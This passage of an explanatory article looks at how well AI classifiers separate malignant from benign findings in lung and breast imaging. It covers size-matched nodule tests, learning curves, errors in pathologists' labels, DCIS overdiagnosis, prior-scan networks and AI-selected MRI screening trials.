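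These percentages describe the cases for which a screening programme most needs help, and the programme should not expect the same rates among everyone it scans. Many people have no nodule at all, and most benign nodules are smaller than the matched ones. The 360 matched nodules made up less than 5% of the benign nodules in the European data. Dropping all 360 from Antonissen and colleagues' full test would have raised its AUC by less than one point.

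The bell curves are also only approximate. In the full incidental test, they predicted that the network would catch 63% of cancers at a specificity of 92%, but it caught 57%. In one part of the European test, the network did better than they predicted.

### What the network gained in practice

That part covered indeterminate nodules, those of 5 to 15 mm, which often lead to an extra scan within months. It included 129 malignant and 2,086 benign nodules. Antonissen and colleagues set each method's threshold low enough to catch every cancer that doctors diagnosed within a year of the scan. The network then cleared 68.1% of the benign nodules, and the formula cleared 47.4%. The network therefore raised about 665 false alarms, 39% fewer than the formula's 1,097.

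This gain required no new scanner or further test, because the network made better use of a scan the patient had already had. The result was also better than the bell curves would imply. With the network's AUC of 0.95 for these cancers, catching 99% of them should mean flagging half of the benign nodules.

The result has two weaknesses. The threshold that catches every cancer in a test depends on the lowest-scoring cancer, and the next group of patients may include one that scores lower. The reference standard also covered only cancers diagnosed within a year. When Antonissen and colleagues counted all the cancers found during the trials, the AUC for indeterminate nodules fell from 0.95 to 0.90. Cancers diagnosed later were evidently harder to tell from benign nodules on the first scan.

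Thresholds may also need to change with the setting. Dinnessen and colleagues adjusted their data on incidental nodules to a realistic 1.1% share of cancers and found that nodules the network gave an average risk of 25% were malignant only about 5% of the time. They suggest that a large nodule is more likely to be cancer in a heavy smoker, while one of the same size in an ordinary hospital patient is often an infection.

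### Nodules that doctors had already found suspicious

Benign nodules can resemble cancers in ways other than size. As in the DeepLN collection, benign nodules with a tissue diagnosis are mostly ones that doctors found suspicious. Suppose 50 of 1,000 benign nodules have spiculated (spiky) edges, and doctors biopsy all 50 but only 10 of the other 950. Spikes appear on 5% of the benign nodules but on 83% of the biopsied ones. Among biopsied nodules, a program gains little from detecting spikes, because doctors have already used them to decide which nodules to biopsy.

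Mu, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning predicts malignancy and metastasis of solid pulmonary nodules*, show how large this selection effect can be. They trained a network on 555 solid nodules from a hospital in Chongqing and tested it on 134 others, 68 malignant and 66 benign. Of the benign nodules, 43 were classed as benign after pathologists examined tissue, and 23 because they had disappeared, shrunk or stayed the same for two years of follow-up. The network separated malignant nodules from the follow-up group with an AUC of 93.5%, and from the tissue group with an AUC of 73.4%. On the bell-curve assumption, its false-positive rate at 95% sensitivity would be about 31% in the follow-up group and 78% in the tissue group.

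The overall AUC of 80.4% is the average of the two figures weighted by 23 and 43. The same network would have scored higher with more follow-up cases in the test, and much lower with none.

Because the groups were small (23 and 43), the true gap could be from about 10 to 30 points by a standard approximation. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the gap but could explain a good part of it. The network had also learned from few cases by current standards, and training on more might have narrowed the gap.

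Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Lung Cancer Prediction Models for Screening-detected, Incidental, and Biopsied Pulmonary Nodules*, compared eight published models, including the Brock formula and Sybil, on nine groups of patients. In one group, doctors at Vanderbilt University had biopsied the nodules of 373 people through a bronchoscope, a tube passed down the airway, and about 62% had cancer. No model did well on these nodules, even those that had done well in screening.

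This is strong evidence that good performance in screening doesn't carry over to suspicious nodules, but it doesn't show that the scans lack the information needed to tell harmless nodules from malignant ones. Most of the imaging programs in the comparison were trained on scans from NLST participants, few of whom had nodules like those seen in a biopsy clinic. DeepLN, which was trained on nodules with a tissue diagnosis, reached an AUC of 0.85 on other such nodules. Its hospital had a different mix of patients, so the results are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that training on cases from the setting where a program will be used could remove some of the errors.

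Selection also makes published averages hard to interpret. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported in June 2026 on a pooled analysis of 21 studies with 7,454 nodules, in which AI had a sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 75%. The share of nodules that were malignant ranged from 5.7% in one study to 91.5% in another. A programme can't use a specificity averaged over such different collections to estimate how many of its own benign nodules the software would clear.

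### Granulomas with edges like a cancer's

A stricter test compares one harmless disease with one cancer that shares the most suspicious features. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation of granulomatous nodules with lobulation and spiculation signs*, chose 139 granulomas and 281 adenocarcinomas from three Chinese hospitals. Pathologists had confirmed every diagnosis. Every nodule was solid, measured 8 to 30 mm, had both bulges and spikes at its edge, and contained no fat or calcium, so the usual cues should fail to distinguish the two diseases.

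Wen and colleagues gave their network three neighbouring slices through each nodule. They first trained it to recognise how far they had rotated an image, a task that needs no diagnoses, and then to tell the two diseases apart. On 113 patients from the two hospitals that had supplied no training cases, its AUC was 0.89. Two junior radiologists scored 0.76 each, and two senior ones 0.84. The comparison probably favours the network, because the radiologists seem to have answered only "benign" or "malignant", and a yes-or-no answer usually gives a lower AUC than a graded score.

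An AUC of 0.89 means the scans contained a good deal of information beyond the visible bulges and spikes. At 95% sensitivity, however, the false-positive rate would still be about 47%. The test included only 43 granulomas, and Wen and colleagues did not match the lesions of the two diseases for size.

Alilou, Prasanna and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Nodule Edge Sharpness Radiomic Biomarker Improves Performance of Lung-RADS*, tried to distinguish adenocarcinomas from granulomas by the sharpness of their borders. Immune cells often gather around an adenocarcinoma, which might blur its border with the lung, while a granuloma should end more abruptly. The team drew short lines across the border of each nodule, from 2 mm inside to 2 mm outside, and measured how quickly the brightness changed along them. Granulomas did tend to have sharper borders.

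A classifier built from the ten best measurements and trained on 145 patients had an AUC of 0.77 on another 145 patients and 0.71 on 62 from an independent hospital, only 11 of whom had granulomas. Two neural networks trained on the same 145 patients reached 0.76 and 0.68 in the larger test. Networks usually need far more training cases than that, so these scores are weak evidence of what a network could learn from the same kind of scan.

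Alilou and colleagues applied the classifier to decisions about follow-up. Lung-RADS rated 135 of the 145 test nodules as suspicious. The classifier could move 62 of these to "probably benign", which usually means another scan in six months instead of an immediate work-up. Of the 62, 46 were granulomas and 16 were cancers. With a much stricter threshold, it moved 36 nodules, of which 30 were granulomas and six were cancers. Both settings would reduce false alarms but delay some cancer diagnoses.

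The two studies may disagree because their granulomas differ. Tuberculosis causes many granulomas in China, whereas fungal infections are a common cause around the Ohio River, where part of the American team works. Unlike Alilou and colleagues, Wen and colleagues also required every nodule to have spikes and bulges. Both studies had few patients, so chance and small training sets could account for much of the remaining disagreement.

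### A learning curve on matched nodules

Tests on matched findings show how much a trained program still confuses them, but not why. Each program above was trained on a fixed set of cases. The Dutch network's AUC of 0.79 may be close to the best that a single scan allows, or it may be limited because the network was trained on only 1,249 cancers. The training-size experiments described earlier vary the number of cases, but they mostly test on easy ones.

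Developers could distinguish between these explanations by training the same network on larger and larger samples, testing every version on the same matched nodules, and checking whether the false alarms keep falling.

Bogdan Obreja and colleagues, from the group that built the Dutch network, have carried out a version of it. They trained the network on random portions of the NLST nodules and tested it on nodules from the Danish trial. Their preliminary results were for a size-matched set of 59 cancers and 118 benign nodules:

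| Share of training set | Malignant nodules in training (approx.) | AUC, size-matched | False positives at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.74 | 77% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.79 | 69% |
| 30% | 300 | 0.81 | 66% |
| 60% | 600 | 0.82 | 64% |

The last column again assumes two bell curves. Using more than 60% of the data brought no clear improvement. RSNA's *Model Predicts Lung Nodule Risk with Fewer Data*, a July 2026 report on the published study, says the gains stopped at 80%, and that with only 20% the network did nearly as well as the 11 clinicians.

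This is the most direct evidence so far that more training cases of the same kind do little to help AI distinguish look-alike nodules. Increasing the number of cancers from 100 to 600 removed about 13 of the 77 points, and most of that reduction came from the first 100 added.

*Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation* (Peeters, Obreja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar, later result from an open competition in which teams received 6,163 NLST nodules, 555 of them malignant. The test set had 156 cancers and 312 size-matched benign nodules from three European trials, all 5 to 15 mm in size. On a random 300 of these, the winning program had an AUC of 0.78, and 65 radiologists averaged 0.70. At the same sensitivity as the radiologists, the program raised 20% fewer false alarms. The network trained on 16,077 nodules had almost the same AUC,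 0.79, but it was tested on a different selection of nodules.

The evidence doesn't establish that the network reached the Bayes error, the lowest error any model could achieve from the same scans. Kellie Archer, a biostatistician at Ohio State University who wrote a commentary on Obreja's study, thinks it did, according to RSNA. The 2021 version of the network, trained on the same collection, had an AUC of 0.86 on almost the same matched nodules, four points above the level at which the later curve flattened. With 59 cancers, some of that difference may be chance, but a program can't be at the limit if another does better from the same scans. Archer also sensibly warns that the results may not hold for other models, which is hard to reconcile with a claim about the Bayes error, since that is the same for every model.

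The small test set also makes a slow improvement hard to detect. The confidence interval around each AUC extends about 0.07 either way. A curve that climbs slowly towards 0.90 would pass within about 0.01 of all four measurements and reach 0.84 with the full training set. Distinguishing that curve from a flat one would require a matched test with many more cancers.

Obreja's team also drew its samples at random, so each larger set contained more nodules of every type, but mostly more common benign ones. Colin Jacobs, the study's senior author, expects little from adding more common cases but thinks rare types, such as unusual cystic nodules and nodules in the airways, would still help. The team's curve can't test that, and a better experiment would keep the total number of training cases fixed, replace some of the ordinary benign nodules with biopsied granulomas and other look-alikes, and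 measure the false-positive rate on matched nodules at a fixed sensitivity.

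## When the diagnosis used for training is itself uncertain

Any experiment of this kind depends on knowing which nodules were really cancer, but some of the diagnoses that developers use as labels are wrong. A program's accuracy may therefore stop improving because of these errors, even though the scans still contain information it could use.

### How developers get their labels

The cheapest label is a radiologist's rating of how suspicious each finding on a scan is, so any mistake that radiologists share goes into the training set. Developers can collect these ratings in bulk by running software over old radiology reports, but the software adds its own mistakes, as it did with the chest X-ray labels described earlier. The reports also don't always mention every harmless finding.

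Follow-up adds information but can still produce wrong labels. Developers usually label a nodule benign if it has not visibly grown after two years. A cancer that takes four years to double in volume would widen from 8 mm to only about 9 mm in those two years, so developers could easily mislabel it. Cancer registries, which are official records of diagnosed cancers, let developers follow thousands of people without examining anyone again. But a registry may show that a person had lung cancer without showing which of their four nodules was cancerous. It can also miss people who moved away, and it never includes undiagnosed cancers.

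A biopsy is the most direct way to diagnose a finding, but the needle can miss the tumour, and two pathologists may diagnose the same tissue differently. Doctors also mainly biopsy findings they suspect are dangerous, so the labels for most harmless findings come from follow-up.

### Training on radiologists' opinions

Many researchers have trained nodule classifiers on a public set of CT scans from the Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC). Grenier, Brun and Mellot (2022), in *The Potential Role of Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer Screening*, point out that studies using this set judged their programs against radiologists' subjective scores and had no definitive record of which nodules were malignant. The developers of the Dutch network, by contrast, used tissue diagnoses for cancers and more than two years of follow-up scans for benign nodules.

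A high score against the LIDC ratings therefore measures agreement with radiologists. In the earlier three-picture example, radiologists would call all 200 spiculated nodules malignant and the other 800 benign. A program trained on their opinions could score 100% against those labels while raising 80 false alarms and missing 30 cancers. More cases with the same kind of label would not expose these mistakes.

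A program trained on radiologists' diagnoses could still be more accurate than an individual radiologist. If each radiologist sometimes misses a spiculated edge when tired, those lapses largely cancel out over thousands of cases, and the program learns the diagnoses radiologists give when they are alert.

### When pathologists reread the same slides

A tissue diagnosis is also an opinion, even though the pathologist can see the cells. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) measured how much these opinions differ. The study used one slide from each of 240 breast biopsies. Three leading breast pathologists diagnosed every slide separately, then met to agree on a reference diagnosis for each. Another 115 pathologists from eight American states each diagnosed 60 of the slides, which gave 6,900 diagnoses to compare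 with the reference diagnoses.

The slides fell into four categories, from least to most serious: plainly benign tissue, atypia, ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) and invasive cancer. In atypia, cells look abnormal and the risk of later cancer is higher. In DCIS, abnormal cells line or fill the milk ducts but have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

| Panel's diagnosis | Same diagnosis | Milder diagnosis | More serious diagnosis |
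|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | – | 13% |
| Atypia | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| DCIS | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – |

The experts also had trouble with atypia. Before their meetings, their separate diagnoses matched the eventual panel diagnosis for only 80% of atypia readings, compared with 97% of DCIS readings. The test probably overstates how much pathologists disagree in ordinary practice, because it included unusually many borderline cases and they could not ask for more slides or special stains. But Healio (2016) reports that reviewers in a population study were also less likely to confirm atypia or DCIS than invasive cancer.

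How much this matters to an imaging program depends on which diagnoses its developers count as cancer. If they include DCIS, the 115 pathologists misclassified about 10% of the panel's cancers as non-cancer and about 10% of its non-cancers as cancer. If they count only invasive disease, those figures fall to about 4% and 1%.

The borderline categories are also hard to separate on a mammogram, where atypia and DCIS can both appear as small clusters of calcifications. Elmore and colleagues found that agreement fell steadily as breast density increased, from 81% for biopsies from almost entirely fatty breasts to 70% for those from extremely dense ones. The difference is modest and the reason for it is unclear, but it means that wrong labels are somewhat more common in the breasts where mammograms are hardest to read. Renggli and colleagues describe the same tendency in other kinds of data, where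 people typically mislabel more cases when the classes are hard to tell apart.

Pathologists agree even less about pigmented skin lesions, which range from ordinary moles to melanoma. In *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017), 187 pathologists each diagnosed 48 slides from a set of 240. At least eight months later, 118 of them diagnosed some or all of the same slides again, without knowing they had seen them before.

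| Class | Agreement with expert panel | Same pathologist repeated the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary mole or mild atypia | 92% | 77% |
| II: moderate atypia | 25% | 35% |
| III: severe atypia or melanoma in situ | 40% | 60% |
| IV: early invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% |
| V: more advanced invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% |

The middle column groups the slides by the panel's diagnosis and the last column by the pathologist's own first diagnosis, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Both figures are lowest for moderate atypia. For one slide, 36 pathologists used 18 different diagnostic terms, although many of these would have led to the same treatment.

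In ordinary practice most of these biopsies are plainly benign, and Elmore and colleagues estimate that an expert panel would confirm 83% of all diagnoses. A developer who knew only that average would badly underestimate the error rate among borderline lesions.

### Random and systematic errors

More training cases average out only the random errors in the diagnoses. A pathologist who gives the same slide two different diagnoses is making at least some random errors. Other errors lean in one direction. When the panel had diagnosed atypia, the breast pathologists gave a milder diagnosis twice as often as a more serious one.

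Suppose one type of lung scar always looks the same on a scan and is always harmless. A program classifies it by majority vote among the labels of its training examples. At hospital A, a clerical fault mislabels 20% of these scars at random. At hospital B, doctors mistake 60% of them for cancer.

| Examples of the scar in training | Chance of learning "cancer", hospital A | Chance of learning "cancer", hospital B |
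|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 65% |
| 11 | 1% | 75% |
| 101 | almost 0% | 98% |

Systematic errors cause harm even when they affect fewer than half of the cases. If doctors mislabelled 30% of the scars as cancer, a well-trained program would give every such scar a 30% probability of cancer. It would rank these harmless scars above nodules with a true risk of 10%, and screening with a low threshold would flag them all.

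Random errors that affect both classes equally leave the ranking intact. If a share ε of the labels is wrong:

P(labelled malignant | image) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × P(malignant | image)

If 10% of labels were wrong, nodules with true malignancy risks of 10%, 30% and 60% would be labeled malignant 18%, 34% and 58% of the time. Their order stays the same, but the differences between them shrink by a fifth, so the program needs roughly 1.6 times as many cases to measure those differences equally well.

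Where cancer is rare, even a small random error rate can make most cancer labels wrong. If 1% of the 9,940 people without cancer in the screening example were wrongly labeled as having it, the training set would contain 99 false cancer labels and at most 60 correct ones.

### How wrong test labels imitate a ceiling

Enlarging the test set does not cure errors in its labels. Suppose that half of the test cases are malignant and that 10% of the labels in each class are wrong at random, close to the figure for the breast slides when DCIS counts as cancer. If the program's own mistakes are unrelated to the labelling mistakes, then:

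measured AUC = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true AUC

A perfect program would score 0.90. An improvement in true AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 would appear as a rise from 0.82 to 0.86. A developer who saw the scores level off near 0.90 might conclude that the images contained no more useful information, when the labels were limiting the score.

Missed diagnoses also inflate the number of false positives. If a program flags a small cancer that nobody diagnoses before follow-up ends, researchers count the flag as a false positive. Longer follow-up could lower the measured false-positive rate without any change to the program.

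Wrong labels can also make a bad program look good. If the doctors at hospital B label the test cases too, a program that calls every scar cancer will agree with 60% of the labels, and a program that correctly clears every scar will agree with only 40%. To detect this, developers need test labels from an independent source, not more cases from hospital B. Test sets are usually much smaller than training sets, so checking their labels carefully takes less work.

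### No gold standard for harm

Even perfect agreement among pathologists would not settle which findings are dangerous. In *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, a commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Adamson and Welch (2019) argue that cancer diagnosis has no gold standard, meaning no test that gives the final answer. Healthcare IT News quotes their definition of cancer as "a tumor destined to cause symptoms". The danger to a patient depends on what the tumour will do, which a pathologist must infer from tissue seen at a single moment.

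A program trained on pathologists' labels has the same limit. Adamson told Cancerworld that the program learns by checking its diagnoses against pathologists' interpretations, so it cannot supply the missing standard. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physician viewpoint*, the commentary concludes that machine learning could expose the problem further but not solve it. *AI Could Aid Cancer Diagnosis, but Caution Is Needed* (Adamson, 2021) warns that better detection of early tumours could reveal cancers that would never harm the patient.

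Even when pathologists all correctly call a tumour invasive, it may grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. This difference between "malignant" and "dangerous" matters much more for some findings than for others. An invasive lung cancer that is already growing quickly will probably do harm if untreated, so a developer loses little by treating the two as equivalent. Doing so is much less accurate for DCIS. EORTC's *Early results from a trial of active surveillance for low-risk DCIS* cites research suggesting that about four in five cases would never become invasive or life-threatening.

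Most AI studies nevertheless count detecting a harmless cancer as a success, because biopsy is their reference standard. Suppose a program flags 400 women, and biopsies find 40 invasive cancers and 10 cases of DCIS. If DCIS counts as cancer, the study records 50 true positives and a positive predictive value of 12.5%. If eight of the DCIS cases would never have caused harm, only 42 of the 400 flags, or 10.5%, found something dangerous, even assuming that every invasive cancer was dangerous. A better program that cleared those eight women would spare them treatment, but the study would record eight missed cancers.

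Researchers can estimate the total amount of overdiagnosis by comparing screened and unscreened groups over many years. They can't tell which patients it affected, so they can't label individual scans "overdiagnosed".

### Proposals for better labels

Having several pathologists diagnose each case would reduce random errors. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. This gain disappears for atypia, where the average agreement rate is 48%. If every slide had that rate, at least two of three pathologists would choose atypia only 47% of the time. Adding pathologists also can't correct a mistake that most of them share. Elmore and colleagues found no evidence that their expert panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' did.

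In a newspaper article, Adamson and Welch propose training AI to recognise an intermediate category between cancer and not cancer. They argue that disagreement is useful information, because a patient whose pathologists disagree about an early cancer has more reason for optimism than one whose pathologists are all sure of the diagnosis. But breast pathologists already have intermediate categories, and of these they agree least on atypia. Each new category also adds a boundary they can disagree about.

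Developers could avoid drawing a new boundary by putting every case without a unanimous diagnosis into the middle category. In the breast study, that would have included 60 of the 240 slides. But the category would grow with the number of pathologists. If each pathologist has a 95% chance of calling a slide cancer, three will all do so 86% of the time, but ten will all do so only 60% of the time. Developers would have to fix the number of pathologists or train the program to predict the share of votes for each diagnosis instead.

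Training on outcomes would address Adamson and Welch's concern more directly. Sybil and Mirai already learn from later events, but those events are cancer diagnoses rather than harm from cancer. A program trained on symptoms or deaths would face another problem, because treatment affects both.

Suppose 20 of every 100 women with DCIS would develop invasive cancer without treatment. Surgeons operate on all 100, and two later develop invasive cancer. A program trained on these records would learn that DCIS carries a 2% risk, which is true only after surgery. If doctors treat the most threatening DCIS most aggressively, those women may do as well as the rest, and the program could learn to ignore the signs that their DCIS was more dangerous.

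### Monitoring DCIS instead of operating

To see what DCIS does without surgery, researchers have to leave some of it in place. In the Dutch LORD trial, women with low-risk DCIS found by screening had either immediate surgery or regular check-ups, with surgery available if needed. The trial randomly assigned its first 73 patients and then let women choose, and about three-quarters chose monitoring. In early results that EORTC reported in March 2026, doctors had diagnosed invasive cancer in 63 of 1,060 monitored women (6%) and 33 of 363 who had surgery (9%). The tumours in the monitored group were slightly larger (9 mm on average, against 6 mm) but no more aggressive.

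Of the 33 cancers in the surgery group, 29 were already present in the tissue that surgeons removed at the start. The original diagnosis of DCIS had missed an invasive cancer in 8% of these women. If the same was true of the monitored women, about 85 of them had invasive cancer when they joined, which is more than the 63 found so far. Many of those 63 may be cancers that the first biopsy missed rather than DCIS that progressed, and other missed cancers may remain undetected. This is only a rough comparison, since the women who chose surgery may have differed from those who chose monitoring.

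The results are reassuring about the first two years, but the trial's main measure is freedom from invasive cancer in the same breast at ten years. The median follow-up was 23 months, according to HealthDay's *EBCC Active Surveillance Seems Safe for Grade 1 to 2 DCIS* (2026). The trial stopped under a protocol rule that applied once 60 patients had invasive cancer, and the researchers are still following the women.

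Results were less encouraging in LORETTA, a trial with a longer time frame in which women with low-risk DCIS took the hormone-blocking drug tamoxifen instead of having surgery. The ASCO Post's *SABCS 2025* reports that 9.8% developed invasive cancer in the same breast, above the trial's limit of 7%. Kefah Mokbel, a London breast surgeon, notes that this was a five-year estimate from 341 women, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2% to 16.1%, and that none had died of breast cancer. Because tamoxifen lowers the risk of breast cancer, the trial doesn't show how untreated DCIS behaves.

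Critics raise the same question about time with COMET, an American trial that randomly assigned women to surgery or monitoring. ESMO's *Active monitoring promising for women with low risk ductal carcinoma in situ* describes an editorial by the surgeons Monica Morrow and Andrea Barrio. They accept that COMET offers reassurance for women with a short life expectancy, but ask why such women are having mammograms at all. They consider the safety of monitoring unproven for everyone else. A British trial, LORIS, closed early with 188 patients, and its ten-year results are not yet available.

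These trials could eventually supply labels based on whether DCIS progresses, but only for the low-risk cases that doctors are willing to monitor. They would also supply few examples of dangerous cases. LORD has produced 63 so far, and some of those were probably invasive from the start. By comparison, the DREAM challenge's training set included 669 women with cancer.

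## Studies that add information instead of cases

More cases and better labels leave a program with the same information about each patient, but some researchers have added new information, such as an earlier scan. In theory, an extra input can't raise the lowest achievable error rate, but only experiments can show how much it helps in practice.

### Adding an earlier scan

The clearest experiment comes from the Dutch group whose single-scan network scored between 0.78 and 0.86 on size-matched nodules. In *Prior CT Improves Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation* (2023), Kiran Vaidhya Venkadesh and colleagues trained a new network to compare two NLST scans, taken at most two years apart, and estimate the chance of cancer within three years. The dataset had 10,508 nodules, 422 of them malignant, from 4,902 people.

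The team tested it on two outside datasets in which the benign nodules were matched to the malignant ones by size. The Danish set had 43 malignant and 86 benign nodules, with scans one year apart. The Italian set had 42 malignant and 84 benign nodules, with scans two years apart. The false-positive rates below use the same bell-curve conversion as before.

| Test set | AUC, latest scan only | AUC, with earlier scan | False positives at 95% sensitivity, latest scan only | False positives at 95% sensitivity, with earlier scan |
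|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 0.85 | 0.91 | 57% | 40% |
| Italian | 0.89 | 0.94 | 46% | 29% |

Both gains in AUC are statistically significant, but their size is uncertain because each set had few cancers. The 95% confidence interval for the Danish AUC of 0.91 runs from 0.85 to 0.97, which corresponds to false-positive rates from 57% down to 16%. The PanCan formula had an AUC of only 0.64 in one set and 0.63 in the other, so nodule size was little help in either.

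On the bell-curve assumption, the earlier scan helped about as much as an independent second test with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.83, which is useful but far from decisive. RSNA's *Deep Learning Model Performs Better at Classifying Lung Nodules* shows a case where the earlier scan made a difference. The single-scan network rated a 78-year-old man's benign nodule, which had both hazy and solid parts, as high-risk. The nodule had not changed in two years, and the two-scan network rated it as low-risk.

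### Why growth doesn't settle every case

An 8 mm nodule that doubles in volume reaches only about 10.1 mm, because volume depends on the cube of the diameter. Radiologists calculate the doubling time from two scans:

doubling time = days between scans × ln 2 / ln(second volume / first volume)

Small measurement errors matter more when the scans are close together. If a radiologist measures an unchanged 8 mm nodule as 8.5 mm after 90 days, the formula gives a doubling time of about 340 days, within the suspicious range of 20 to 400 days. The same error after a year gives about 1,400 days, which suggests a benign nodule. Waiting longer makes growth easier to measure but also gives a cancer more time to grow.

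Even perfect measurements would leave some overlap, because different diseases can grow at the same rate. Some cancers enlarge slowly because many of their cells die as others divide. One of the malignant nodules that RSNA shows had a doubling time of 481 days, so the 400-day rule alone would have missed it. But it had a spiculated edge, and even the single-scan network gave it a high score. Infections enlarge as fluid and inflammatory cells collect. Ordinary pneumonia usually changes within weeks, but a fungal infection or a tuberculoma can grow over several months, as many cancers do.

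*Longitudinal lung cancer prediction convolutional neural network model improves the classification* covers a longer series of scans, with 48 benign and 32 malignant nodules that each had at least three successive CT scans before diagnosis. The researchers scored each scan separately with an existing program. On the first scans, the scores of the two groups did not differ significantly. Over time, the scores of the malignant nodules kept rising, while those of the benign nodules stayed fairly stable.

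The poor result on the first scans is partly due to selection. Nodules that looked clearly malignant at the start would usually have gone to biopsy before a third scan, so the study mostly contains cases that were hard from the beginning. But unlike in the experiment by Venkadesh and colleagues, the program stayed the same throughout, so the later separation must have come from the new scans.

### Better information or a better model

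The two Dutch networks differed in more than their input. The researchers trained the newer one on a different selection of nodules and had to change its design to accept two scans. A better single-scan network might therefore have matched it, so the lowest false-positive rate possible with a single scan could be below the 57% measured on the latest Danish scan.

The gain can't be explained by more cancers in training, because the newer network learned from 422 malignant nodules and the older one from 1,249. Obreja's learning curve also suggests that the earlier scan mattered. On size-matched Danish nodules, raising the number of cancers in training from about 200 to 600 removed roughly five percentage points of false positives at 95% sensitivity, while adding the earlier scan removed about 17. The comparison is rough because the second test included only people with two suitable scans.

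Researchers could strengthen this evidence by training two networks of the same design and size on the same nodules, one with the real earlier scan and the other with a copy of the latest scan in its place. Any consistent difference between the two would then come from the earlier scan. Repeating this with larger training sets would show whether the advantage shrinks as the single-scan version improves.

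At a person's first screen, when false positives are most common, there is also no earlier scan for comparison unless they have had a chest CT for another reason. In the analysis by Su and colleagues, the false-positive rate fell by more than half after the first screen. Comparison with earlier scans probably explains part of that drop, because a nodule that hasn't changed no longer needs to count as positive. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Refining Lung Cancer Screening* also cites studies in which using both baseline and later scans under Lung-RADS reduced false positives.

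### Adding another kind of image

A different imaging method can separate two findings that look the same on X-ray if they differ in some other physical or biological property, but each method has its own look-alikes.

| Method | What it measures | Harmless findings that can resemble cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomosynthesis (three-dimensional mammography) | X-ray absorption at different depths | Scars and benign masses |
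| Ultrasound | Echoes from boundaries between tissues | Benign solid growths and cysts with thick contents |
| Contrast-enhanced mammography | Where injected iodine collects | Benign growths with a rich blood supply, inflammation |
| Contrast-enhanced MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) | How quickly an injected agent enters and leaves tissue | Active glandular tissue, benign growths, inflammation |
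| PET (positron emission tomography) | Uptake of a radioactive tracer, usually a form of sugar | Infections and other inflammation |

Tomosynthesis helps with normal tissue that overlaps in a flat mammogram, as in the tests by Truong Vu and colleagues. But it still measures X-ray absorption, so it helps less with a benign mass that has the same density and shape as a tumour.

Contrast agents add information about blood supply. Many tumours grow new, leaky blood vessels as they expand, and the injected agent collects around these vessels. Normal breast tissue also takes up some of the agent, in amounts that vary with hormones, and this uptake can hide a tumour or look like one.

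PET shows how actively tissue uses sugar. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2022) point out in *The value of AI in the Diagnosis, Treatment, and Prognosis* that inflamed tissue and tumours can have the same density on CT and both show high sugar uptake. In such cases, adding PET does little to help tell them apart. They also show an invasive adenocarcinoma and an inflammatory granuloma that both took up no sugar tracer. PET images are much less sharp than CT images, so the signal from a small nodule spreads into the surrounding lung and appears weaker than it is. This makes PET least reliable for the small nodules that screening finds.

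Most trials of added breast imaging have aimed to find more cancers rather than to reduce false positives. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes J-START, a Japanese trial that randomly assigned women in their forties to mammography alone or mammography with ultrasound. Adding ultrasound raised sensitivity from 77% to 91% and roughly halved the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screens. The paper lists further visits and false positives among the disadvantages of extra imaging.

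### MRI for women with normal mammograms

ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial published in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026, used AI to choose which women could be offered MRI after a normal mammogram. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, reports that the AI scored the mammograms of 59,810 women and rated 4,555 (7.6%) high-risk. Of these, 1,315 joined the trial. Researchers randomly assigned 663 to be offered one MRI scan and 652 to ordinary screening.

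The program, AISmartDensity, calculates three scores from a woman's mammogram and averages them. The first estimates her risk of developing cancer within five years, the second how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour on a mammogram, and the third how strongly the mammogram suggests that she already has cancer.

The main outcome was delayed detection within 27 months, defined as an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm, or cancer in the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports this outcome in 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group and 26.1 per 1,000 in the other group, or about three women compared with 17. The interval cancer rate was 19.4 per 1,000 lower in the MRI group.

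The 4.8 figure apparently leaves out tumours found by the extra MRI. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the trial's interim results, in which a quarter of those tumours measured at least 17 mm at surgery. That would be about nine women, three times as many as the final rate implies. This problem doesn't affect the drop in interval cancers, which accounts for most of the difference between the groups.

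The interim results also include the false alarms among the 559 women who had the scan. Radiologists cleared 464 of the women and flagged the other 95.

| Rating of the MRI | Women | Cancer | Harmless on biopsy | Still in follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably benign | 54 | 7 | 24 | 23 |
| Suspicious | 27 | 17 | 9 | 1 |
| Highly suspicious | 14 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| All flagged | 95 | 36 | 35 | 24 |

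About half of the 71 biopsies found cancer, which is a high share for screening. Swedish doctors usually biopsy "probably benign" findings instead of watching them. Leaving those findings alone would have avoided 24 of the 35 biopsies that found no cancer, but it would have missed seven of the 36 cancers. Cancer accounted for 58% of the flagged masses, compared with 18% of the areas where the contrast agent had collected but there was no mass.

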